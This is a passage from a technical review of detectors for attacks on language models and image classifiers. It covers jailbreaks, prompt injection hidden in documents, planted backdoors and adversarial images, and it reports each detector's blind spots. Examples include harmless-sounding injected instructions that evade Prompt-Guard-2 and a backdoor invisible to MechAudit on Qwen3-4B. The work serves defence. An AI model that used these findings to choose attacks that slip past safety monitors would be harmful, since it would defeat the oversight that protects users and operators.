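Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the detectors. They adapted HiddenDetect for text-only prompts, and GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. Differences in set-up can change results a lot. On Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.813 for GradSafe and 0.940 for their own method, MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues used GradSafe's official settings and measured 0.937 for GradSafe and 0.935 for MTK. The two tests used slightly different lists of families, but MTK's result barely changed, so much of its lead in the first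 test probably came from how Zhang and colleagues ran GradSafe.

But the reversals between families don't depend on the adapted versions. In Zhang and colleagues' Llama-2 results, GradSafe scores higher than HiddenDetect on SAA (0.886 to 0.615) but lower on Zulu (0.733 to 0.921).

### Replacing 200 reference prompts

MTK's scores depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. Zhang and colleagues tried banks from different sources and considered the detector robust, with AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.929 on Llama-2. Averages like these can hide big changes for a single attack family. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks for Mistral and kept everything else fixed, the TPR on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The perfect score in the tables above comes from MTK's default random seed. Over 50 seeds, the median was 30.3%.

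To find out whether the type of reference prompt causes such changes, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with SAA-style ones that weren't in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the Isolation Forest and reset the threshold each time. The table gives the TPR on SAA first and the mean TPR on the other eleven families second, averaged over three banks:

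| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-style replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the TPR on SAA rises from 0.2% to 100% with SAA-style replacements and doesn't change with ordinary ones. Because the two banks are the same size and differ only in those 200 prompts, the type of prompt must have caused the difference. But the SAA-style replacements also lower the mean TPR on the other families, by about six points on Llama-3 and seven on Vicuna.

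MTK's formula suggests how this works. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer harmful references ahead of their nearest clean ones than clean prompts do. By this measure they look cleaner than clean prompts, which is only mildly unusual. The SAA-style references, however, should lie very close to new SAA prompts. If all 200 of these references came before the ten nearest clean ones, the average rank would rise by 200, and the forest would almost certainly detect the change. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiment measured detection rates and not this step.

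Mistral is a clear exception. The TPR on SAA falls from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the mean on the other families falls from 47.2% to 9.5%. Most of the second drop doesn't occur with ordinary replacements, so the SAA-style prompts caused it, but it isn't clear how. MTK's released settings for Mistral take the new prompt's internal state from a different layer than the reference prompts' states, which may contribute to the drop.

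A few odd reference prompts can also affect detection. MTK's default bank for Llama-2 contains three prompts with formatting errors, and these often rank close to SAA prompts. Across 50 banks, AUROC on SAA tended to rise with the number of these errors in the bank (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary harmful ones lowered the AUROC.

The experiment establishes a cause for one detector, one target family and four small models. It doesn't show that reference data explain the misses of GradSafe or the probe. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published jailbreaks, without adjusting them to avoid the detectors. They counted every attack prompt, whether or not it worked, because they didn't trust automatic judges of harm enough to exclude failed attacks. Of 40 answers that one judge had labelled harmful, only three met their stricter standard.

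### Fixed thresholds when the attack type changes

Prompt injection is a related attack, in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or other text that a language model will read. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each threshold for a 1% FPR on ordinary standalone prompts and kept it fixed while changing the attack. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacks missed and the second is the FPR on the clean inputs for that test:

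| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injection | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Harmful instruction in a document | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Harmless-sounding instruction in a document | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
| Jailbreak | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |

ProtectAI-v2 misses fewer standalone injections than the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 but more jailbreaks. The jailbreak comparison is misleading because Prompt-Guard-2 also flags 19.6% of the clean prompts in that test, while ProtectAI-v2 flags 1.3%. ProtectAI-v2 separates jailbreaks from clean prompts better, with an AUROC of 0.986 compared with 0.955. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) withheld each dataset from training in turn and found that the best threshold for a linear probe can also differ between datasets.

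Biswas then reset the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on the clean documents. Because the clean documents had high scores, the thresholds had to rise, and the detectors missed even more of the harmless-sounding instructions, between 96.0% and 100%. The three detectors could barely distinguish these instructions from the clean documents, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.63 on this attack.

The wording of the instruction and the text around it seem to explain much of this failure. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The added length didn't cause the drop, since the probability was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around the instruction but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral filler. Prompt-Guard-2 gave such instructions a score close to zero in either case, and responded more to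 harmful wording. Both patterns come from one collection of documents, with the instruction always at the end.

Biswas also tried a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the detector. It had an AUROC of 0.909 on the harmless-sounding instructions but missed 80.5% of them at its fixed threshold. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold. There was some room to lower it, since the FPR on clean documents was only 0.1%. But MTK's results on SAA show that an AUROC above 0.9 doesn't guarantee good detection at a low FPR, even with a threshold set on suitable data. Resetting Qwen's threshold for a 1% FPR on the clean documents and measuring its TPR again would test Biswas's explanation directly.

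## Withholding whole attack types from language-model detectors

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so developers need to estimate how a detector will handle attacks that don't exist yet. They usually do this with a holdout, which is data they leave out of training and then test the detector on. The interpretation of the result depends on what they left out.

### One attack, one category or one dataset

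| Left out of training | What a good result rules out | What could still help the detector |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | The detector needed examples of that exact attack | Closely related attacks in the training data |
| One category of attacks | The detector needed a close relative of the attack | Wording or formatting common to all the attacks in the study |
| One dataset | The detector needed to see the quirks of that collection | The same kind of attack in other collections |

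How well a detector does on a withheld dataset can depend on which other datasets are withheld with it. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a linear probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when only the tested collection was missing from its training data, but 44.6% when both were missing, so training on one collection had been helping with the other. Withholding more data can also improve results. The probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail, a collection of emails with hidden instructions, when its training data lacked the other two collections of hidden instructions as well as LLMail.

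### Forty attacks on five models

*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of the attack and category holdouts, with 40 attack mechanisms, five in each of eight categories. Six of the categories are familiar: optimised strings, prompts refined by trial and error, rewording and persuasion, encodings, many-turn conversations and prompt injection. The seventh is false entries planted in a database or memory that the model uses. The eighth is backdoors planted in the model itself, which a trigger in the prompt sets off.

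They ran all 40 on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and kept the attempts that failed.

Their detector, MechAudit, records the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. It shortens each state with a fixed random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix, and resamples the results to 21 evenly spaced depths, because the models have different numbers of layers. It also computes seven summaries at each depth, such as the size of the state and how much it changed from the previous layer. Each measurement f then becomes

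z = (f − c) / s

Here c is the median measurement for clean prompts on that model, and s is the distance between their 10th and 90th percentiles. If c is 10 and s is 4, a measurement of 22 becomes 3. Scaled values are clipped to the range from −20 to 20.

The detector then runs two tests. In the first, 400 randomised decision trees, trained on clean and attacked prompts, score how closely the new prompt resembles known attacks. The second measures the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from a distribution fitted only to clean prompts. MechAudit raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. To keep the overall false-positive rate near 1%, Guo and colleagues allowed each test 0.5%. They set the thresholds on difficult clean prompts, including encoded text and harmless discussions of security.

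With the tested attack missing from the training data, MechAudit caught 81.1% of attacked prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.70%. With the attack's whole category missing, it caught 78.1% at 0.66%. The drop is surprisingly small, given that related attacks resemble each other inside the model. Guo and colleagues could assign a withheld attack to the right category 82.5% of the time from how far it moved the model's internal state at each depth, compared with 12.5% by guessing. MechAudit's detection rate evidently doesn't depend much on having attacks from the same category in the training data.

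Most of the detector's success comes from its decision trees, which were trained on other attacks and caught 78.4% of the withheld ones on their own. Adding the Mahalanobis test, which could in principle flag any unusual input, raised this to only 81.1%. A Mahalanobis detector alone caught just 15.1%.

MechAudit also needs clean data from each model it protects. When Guo and colleagues withheld both a model and an attack category and used a threshold set on another model, the TPR fell to 5.0%, even though the AUROC was still 0.915.

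### The best average and the worst blind spots

Guo and colleagues compared MechAudit with four other detectors on the same prompts. Two are their own versions of published methods: PIShield, which uses a linear probe on one layer, and Sentinel, which combines small neural networks from several layers. Another is a linear classifier that uses all the layers. The last doesn't use the model at all and looks only for patterns of words and characters in the prompt. These are the results with the tested attack withheld:

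| Detector | Mean TPR | TPR on its worst attack | Attacks with a TPR of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 92.7% | 0.0% | 37 of 40 |
| All-layer linear | 90.7% | 0.5% | 38 of 40 |
| MechAudit | 81.1% | 50.4% | 40 of 40 |
| PIShield-style | 32.1% | 4.3% | 0 of 40 |
| Sentinel-style | 28.1% | 4.5% | 0 of 40 |

The word-pattern detector ranks first by mean TPR but last by TPR on its worst attack, while MechAudit ranks third by mean TPR and first by worst attack. The word-pattern detector's failures barely lower its mean because they are concentrated in a few attacks. If it misses more than half the prompts from three attacks, it must catch more than 97% of the prompts from the other 37, on average.

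The worst-attack figure can also mislead, because a detector that does poorly on every attack can rank above one that does very well on nearly all of them but fails completely on one. The PIShield-style and Sentinel-style detectors rank above the all-layer linear one on this figure, although neither catches even half the prompts from any attack. The last column of the table helps to distinguish these cases.

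The attacks that the word-pattern detector misses are probably backdoors, since a short trigger gives it little text to work with. The category results fit this guess, because on its worst withheld category it caught 41.4%, about what one would expect if it missed three of the five attacks completely and caught the other two.

MechAudit also has most trouble with backdoors, and its 50.4% is less reassuring than it looks because it is an average over five models. These are its TPRs, in percent, on three backdoor attacks:

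| Backdoor | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 76.8 | 12.5 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| Universal Jailbreak Backdoors | 71.4 | 4.5 | 92.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 | 53.9 |
| Instructions as Backdoors | 0.0 | 99.1 | 63.4 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

MechAudit has a complete blind spot for one of these backdoors on Qwen3-4B, although Guo and colleagues present the lack of complete blind spots as its main advantage. Its results on the other four models don't help someone who uses Qwen3-4B. Of the 200 combinations of attack and model, nine have a TPR below 50%. MechAudit still does better than the word-pattern detector, since a mean of 0.0% implies that the word-pattern detector missed its worst attack on every model.

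How much the worst case matters also depends on what the attacker can access. Planting a backdoor requires access to the model or its training data. An attacker without that access would have to use one of the other 35 attacks, and the lowest mean TPR among those is 69.3%, for a persuasion attack.

### Detecting an attack and predicting its success

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in an earlier holdout study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They used 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests to build 10,800 jailbreak attempts, and trained linear and non-linear probes on the internal states of five open models. When the training data included all the attack methods, accuracy was at least 70%, and above 80% on three of the models.

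Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and withheld one at a time. Accuracy on the withheld method was often worse than chance, and few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which every type of probe did better. They concluded that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

However, the detectors in the two studies had different tasks. MechAudit separates attacked prompts from clean ones. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so every prompt in their test was an attempted attack. A detector could correctly classify all of these prompts as attacks and still fail to predict which would succeed.

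Guo and colleagues' data suggest that detecting an attack is much easier than predicting whether it will succeed. When they tried to predict success, the best AUROC was 0.512 on models in the training data and 0.518 with both the attack and the model withheld. MechAudit's AUROC for detecting that an attack was present was 0.993. The success predictors used more condensed measurements than MechAudit does, so more detailed measurements might have improved their predictions. But decision trees that used only MechAudit's summaries still had an AUROC of 0.989 for detecting attacks, so condensing the measurements doesn't necessarily ruin performance.

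The probes in the earlier study may have predicted success so well on familiar attacks partly because they learned which methods tend to work. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80 of 100 prompts and attack B on 20 of 100. A predictor that gives every A prompt a score of 2 and every B prompt a score of 1 doesn't separate successes from failures within either attack, so its AUROC on each is 0.5. If the tester pools all 200 prompts, its AUROC is 0.8. Guo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Their best success predictor had an AUROC of 0.656 when they pooled the prompts and 0.512 when they scored each combination of attack and model separately.

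A probe that relied on this would have little information for judging a new method, and it could easily do worse than guessing if the new method looked like an old one that usually failed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the probes must also have found something that affects compliance. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to change the models' internal states while the models answered. Pushing the states in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success made the models comply with more harmful requests, and pushing the other way made them refuse more.

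The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, but they also used different models, attacks and probes. To settle the question, someone could train the same probe twice on the same prompts, once to detect attacks and once to predict whether they succeed, and withhold the same attack methods each time.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

If all the malicious prompts in a study share some formatting, a detector can pass an attack holdout by learning that formatting, because the withheld attack has it too. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a pattern that gives the right answer in the test data but has little to do with the task.

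*When Benchmarks Lie* looks for shortcuts by withholding datasets. Its benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher mixes the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so prompts from every collection appear in both training and testing. The alternative is to withhold each collection in turn. These are the AUROCs for linear probes on four models:

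| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A detector can also wrongly flag clean prompts of a kind missing from its training data. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron collection when its training data included other messages from that collection, and 17.4% when it didn't. Results for the same attack can also vary widely between models. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in tool outputs, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

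Some of the drop in AUROC may come from how the study calculated it. Each withheld dataset requires its own probe, and the AUROC pools the scores from all these probes. If one probe gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. But the ranking within some datasets was also poor. With the Llama probe, AUROC on individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

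Several of the collections contain only malicious prompts and several contain only clean ones, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by recognising which collection they came from. This shortcut is easy to learn. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's collection from the model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by guessing.

To find which features depend on particular datasets, the study used a sparse autoencoder and measured each feature's *retention*:

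r = the lowest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

Here w is the feature's weight in a probe trained on every dataset, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A negative retention means the weight changes sign, so a feature that counted as evidence of an attack becomes evidence against one.

One feature in the study looked like a good sign of an attack because it fired much more often on malicious prompts than on clean ones. Its retention was only 3%, because its weight almost disappeared when the training data lacked one mixed collection, called jayavibhav. For example, if its weight in the full probe were 2, its weight without jayavibhav would be 0.06. A prompt that activated the feature at a strength of 1.5 would then get 3 points towards "malicious" from the full probe and 0.09 from the probe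 trained without jayavibhav. Leaving out some other dataset might give a weight of 1.8, for a ratio of 0.9, but retention records the lowest ratio.

The study counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 30% and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 70%. A feature can also lose weight for a harmless reason, such as weight shifting to another feature with similar information.

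The evidence doesn't show that these shortcuts cause the drop in performance. Removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe only changed its mean AUROC on withheld mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently made up for the loss. The paper therefore treats retention as a diagnosis and makes no causal claim.

Standard remedies didn't help much either. The study tested seven, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe so that its features don't reveal the dataset. They changed accuracy on withheld datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst was deleting the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference.

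This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. InjecAgent is a plausible example. The format of a tool's output identifies the dataset, but tool outputs are also where this kind of attack occurs in practice. A method that removes all information about the dataset could also remove information that helps to detect attacks.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, provide more direct evidence for shortcuts. They found that simple detectors based on short sequences of words did about as well as probes on the model's internal states. They also ran controlled experiments, including some on datasets with the harmful meaning removed, and concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction phrasing rather than whether a request was harmful.

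In MechAudit's tests, the word-pattern detector caught 92.7% of prompts from withheld attacks and 91.5% from withheld categories, so most of the attacks must share some wording or formatting. Guo and colleagues paired clean and attacked prompts on the same tasks, which makes it harder for a detector to rely on the topic. But they didn't withhold a dataset, so it's unclear how close MechAudit would come to its 78.1% on prompts from a different source. MechAudit did better than the word-pattern detector on that detector's worst attack, which shows that it picks up something beyond wording.

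Withholding datasets doesn't make the choice of attack any less important. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared its Llama probe with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, and set the probe's threshold so that both had an FPR of 3.0%. These are the TPRs, in percent, with the tested dataset missing from the probe's training data:

| Detector | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Attempts to extract secrets |
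|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Linear probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |

Llama Guard leads by more than 33 points on the requests it was designed for and trails by at least 26 on everything else. The false positive rate is the same, so it can't explain the reversal.

### Novel jailbreaks in text and images

Some studies report almost no loss on withheld attacks. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to recognise jailbreaks and withheld one rhetorical strategy at a time. With every strategy represented in training, the true positive rate (TPR) was 98.3%. The TPR on a withheld strategy was 100% for telling the model to act as a superior model and for claiming to switch on an unrestricted mode. It was 96% for role play and for pretending that the model had already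 been jailbroken. The lowest was 92%, for prompts that give the model a moral reason to break its rules.

These results are hard to compare with those for MechAudit, because the strategies are much more alike. Three of the five belong to the same broader group, so when the researchers withheld one of them, the other two stayed in the training data. The moral appeals had no such close relatives, which may be why they were the hardest to detect. Hawkins and colleagues also labeled most of the jailbreaks by strategy using a classifier with an accuracy of a little over 80%, so some examples of a withheld strategy may have stayed in the training data under another label. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection, and many mention ChatGPT or OpenAI, which a detector could easily use as a shortcut.

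Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, went further and left every attack out of training. They trained their detector, LoD, only on ordinary safe and unsafe questions with matching images. LoD is for models that take both images and text. At each layer of the model, a linear classifier estimates how likely the model is to regard the input as unsafe. An autoencoder learns the usual pattern of these estimates for safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the detector's score.

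LoD was tested on five attacks. MML encrypts the request and has the model decode it from the image and text together. JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, and HADES builds the harmful content into an image. VAJM uses gradients to make small pixel changes, and UMK does the same and adds an optimised piece of text. The table gives the AUROCs on LLaVA, one of three models in the study. It includes JailGuard, one of the older detectors, which uses the model's responses to eight variants of the input.

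| Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.969 | 0.768 | 0.056 | 0.730 | 0.056 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.453 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.867 | 0.453 |
| JailGuard | 0.616 | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.616 |
| LoD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

GradSafe and JailGuard have almost the same mean AUROC, but GradSafe is perfect on one attack and ranks nearly every UMK input as safer than a clean one. Among the three older detectors, HiddenDetect has the highest mean AUROC and JailGuard has the highest minimum. GradSafe's AUROC on UMK also depends on the model, at 0.056 on LLaVA and 0.966 on Qwen2.5-VL.

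LoD's scores are nearly perfect on all three models, but they depend on which safe inputs the test uses. The safe questions came from one collection, and most of the attacks started from harmful questions in another, so part of LoD's success may come from distinguishing harmful topics from safe ones. When Liang and colleagues kept the attacks but took the safe questions from a different collection, LoD's lowest AUROC fell from 0.9997 to 0.891. The 0.891 was for MML on a model called CogVLM, where GradSafe still had an AUROC of 1.000.

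Liang and colleagues had chosen LoD's thresholds using a third collection of safe inputs. On all three models, the new safe questions scored above the threshold on average, so LoD would probably raise many false alarms at those settings.

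## Why no detector is best against every attack, and what combining them gains

Changes that help a detector catch one attack often make it worse at catching another. Better data and more careful training can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it. Even a developer who knew exactly what clean inputs looked like would have to choose which attacks to prioritise catching.

### The best test for one known attack

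Suppose a developer knows how common every possible input is among clean inputs, and how common it is among inputs from one particular attack. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

Λ(x) = p_attack(x) / p_clean(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the test that raises an alarm when Λ(x) exceeds a threshold has the highest TPR of all tests with the same FPR.

This is because the ratio measures how much the detection rate rises for each percentage point of FPR. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of clean inputs and 20% of attacked ones, and another makes up 4% and 40%. Their ratios are 20 and 10. A developer who can accept an FPR of 4% could flag every input of the second kind and catch 40% of the attacks. Flagging all of the first kind and three-quarters of the second gives the same FPR but catches 50%.

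Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled way to detect outliers, not just a fix for detectors that fail. But the developer has to supply a distribution for the outliers, and the test depends on that distribution.

### Two attacks in two dimensions

Suppose a detector takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂. On clean inputs they are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Attack A adds 2 to the first measurement, and attack B adds 2 to the second. Their likelihood ratios are

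Λ_A = exp(2x₁ − 2) and Λ_B = exp(2x₂ − 2)

An input at (3, 0) is about 55 times as common under attack A as among clean inputs, but only about a seventh as common under attack B. The best alarm region for A is everything to the right of a vertical line, and the best region for B is everything above a horizontal one. Here are four tests, each with an FPR of about 5%:

| Test | Alarm when | TPR against A | TPR against B |
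|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | x₁ > 1.645 | 64% | 5% |
| Second coordinate | x₂ > 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| Distance from the centre | x₁² + x₂² > 5.99 | 42% | 42% |
| Either coordinate | x₁ > 1.96 or x₂ > 1.96 | 53% | 53% |

No single test with this FPR is best against both attacks. By the lemma, none can catch more than 64% of attack A, because many of A's inputs look just like clean ones. Any test that reaches 64% must use essentially the same alarm region as the first-coordinate test, so it catches only 5% of B.

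The either-coordinate test gives each coordinate half of the false-alarm budget, about 2.5%, so it catches 11 percentage points less of each attack than the test designed for that attack. The best test that treats A and B equally uses the average of their likelihood ratios, and it does hardly better, also catching about 53% of each. The 11-point loss comes from not knowing which attack to expect. MEAD's toy detector showed a similar drop in detection when it was trained on two attack objectives at once.

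Distance from the centre does worse because it uses some of its allowed false alarms on regions that neither attack uses. Covering those regions can help against other attacks. Against an attack that *subtracts* 2 from the first measurement, distance still catches 42%, while the either-coordinate test catches only about 2.5%.

### Why an AUROC can fall below one half

Attack C moves every input towards the centre by halving both measurements, so (2, 1) becomes (1, 0.5). This halves all the distances, so the attacked inputs look more normal than the clean ones by the distance score, which has an AUROC of 0.2 on this attack.

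This number comes from comparing one attacked input with one clean one. Squared distance from the centre follows an exponential distribution on clean inputs, and the attack divides it by four. The attacked input therefore scores higher only if one exponential draw is more than four times another, which has a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

At a 5% FPR, the distance test catches about six in a million of C's inputs. The best test for C instead flags inputs within 0.32 of the centre. Its AUROC is 0.8, but it catches only 19% of C's inputs at a 5% FPR because many clean inputs also lie near the centre. It would also perform very poorly against attacks A and B.

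An AUROC below one half therefore means that the attack tends to move inputs towards whatever counts as normal under the score, such as high confidence or the middle of the clean data.

The effect can be much stronger in high dimensions. With 3,072 independent standard normal measurements, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly every clean input lies between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The centre has the highest probability density, yet clean inputs practically never fall near it. An attack that shrinks inputs by 5% lowers the AUROC of the distance score to about 0.002.

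In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) suggest that this gap between where the density is highest and where typical samples lie may explain why density models often rate outliers as more normal than ordinary images. Glow and PixelCNN++, for example, did this with images of house numbers.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour the simpler explanation that the models' estimates are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, however many samples they took. A perfect model should therefore give house numbers a probability of zero, and a detector based on it would separate them perfectly from CIFAR-10's images. On this view, better models could fix the failures in those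 tests, which aren't caused by distance from a true centre.

### Every score has a blind spot

But Zhang and colleagues also prove that every detector, even one with perfect knowledge of the clean data, does no better than chance on some distribution of outliers.

The distance score shows how the proof works. Suppose an attacker moves each clean input around its circle until it lies on the positive half of the first axis, so that (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1, 0) and (−1.2, 1.6) becomes (2, 0). Every input keeps its distance from the centre, so the distribution of scores stays the same. The TPR therefore equals the FPR at any threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5. But the change would be obvious on a plot, because the new inputs all lie on a single line.

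The same trick works for almost any score, because a score reduces an input to one number. When different inputs share a score, someone can shift probability among them without changing how often each score occurs. Which outliers a detector misses depends on the score it uses. At a 5% false positive rate, the first-coordinate test catches 26% of the inputs on the line, but it misses attack B.

The proof concerns detectors that judge one input at a time. A detector given a hundred of these inputs together could easily detect the line. The proof also allows any distribution of outliers, while a real attacker has to fool the model and usually has to stay within a perturbation budget. The attacker may therefore be unable to produce the inputs that a particular detector misses. But a developer who claims that a detector catches every attack needs an argument about what attackers can do, because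 good results on a list of attacks don't establish that claim.

### Training on several attacks

Developers can still try to cover the attacks they expect by training a detector on more of them. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) tested how much this helps when examples are scarce. They turned each image into 2,048 numbers using SimCLR, a network that learns without labels to match different views of the same picture. A linear classifier then separated clean images from attacked ones.

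The eight attacks on ImageNet were unusually varied. Besides PGD and CW, they included attacks that change the colours, bend the image, alter its JPEG compression, or are designed to make changes people won't notice. Detectors trained on 100 examples of one attack had an average accuracy of 64.7% on the other seven. Detectors trained on five examples from each of seven attacks, 35 in total, averaged 66.5% on the eighth. With 20 examples of each, the average rose to 71.1%.

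So variety made up for having far fewer examples, but the gain from 35 examples was only 1.8 points and depended on which single attack was used for comparison. Detectors trained on LPA, one of the attacks designed to be hard for people to notice, averaged 69.2% on the others, which is better than the 35-example mixture. Variety also didn't help with CW. With CW left out of training, accuracy on it was 51.5% with five examples of each other attack and 51.1% with 20, about the same as guessing. The CW examples came from a different set of photographs than the rest, which may have contributed to the low accuracy.

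Choosing the right single attack is hard in advance, as another detector shows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, take the outputs of five layers of an image classifier and treat them as a five-word sentence. A small network of a kind designed to judge whether a text is positive or negative then decides whether the image is clean. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-100, in percent:

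| Classifier | Detector trained on | DeepFool | EAD | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | DeepFool | 94.5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-34 | PGD, 8/255 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-34 | PGD, 0.02 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Inception-V3 | DeepFool | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| Inception-V3 | PGD, 8/255 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 99.9 | 92.4 |
| Inception-V3 | PGD, 0.02 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 99.1 | 57.5 |

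With ResNet-34, a detector trained on DeepFool detects every attack well except AutoAttack, whose inputs it tends to score as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. Training on PGD at the smaller budget of 0.02 is a better choice, with an AUROC of at least 84% on every attack. With Inception-V3, however, training on PGD at that budget leaves the detector close to chance on AutoAttack, and DeepFool is the safer choice.

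The AutoAttack result with ResNet-34 is odd because AutoAttack consists largely of PGD variants, and the DeepFool-trained detector detects ordinary PGD well. Wang and colleagues generated the two attacks with different software, so differences in how the software prepares images could partly explain the result.

### Choosing training attacks that differ

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, try to choose training attacks systematically. They start with ten attacks and train a network to tell them apart. They then group attacks whose examples look alike to this network, and take one attack from each group. Among the possible choices, they prefer the one with the highest value of

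coverage = (spread of the examples within each chosen attack, added up) / (difference between the chosen attacks and all ten together)

A high value means that the chosen attacks vary a lot and together resemble the full set. Finally, the researchers train a detector on the chosen attacks and test it on seven others.

Attacks with similar formulas aren't always in the same group. With the ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, PGD is in the same group as FGSM, while BIM is in a different one, even though PGD and BIM are nearly identical. With VGG-16, PGD and BIM are in the same group. A developer probably can't judge which attacks are different enough from their formulas alone.

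Choosing from different groups helped only slightly. With ResNet-18, average accuracy on the unseen attacks was 93.9% for choices from different groups and 92.2% for choices from a single group. With VGG-16, the averages were 87.8% and 87.5%, and the best single-group choice beat six of the eight mixed choices. The experiment may understate the benefit, because every version of the detector also used a few examples of all ten attacks in a step meant to help it adapt to new attacks.

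The same varied training helped some older detectors and harmed others. This table shows average accuracy on the seven unseen attacks with a ResNet-18 classifier, in percent. The first figure in each pair is for training on one attack, averaged over all ten possible choices, and the second is for training on the varied selection:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
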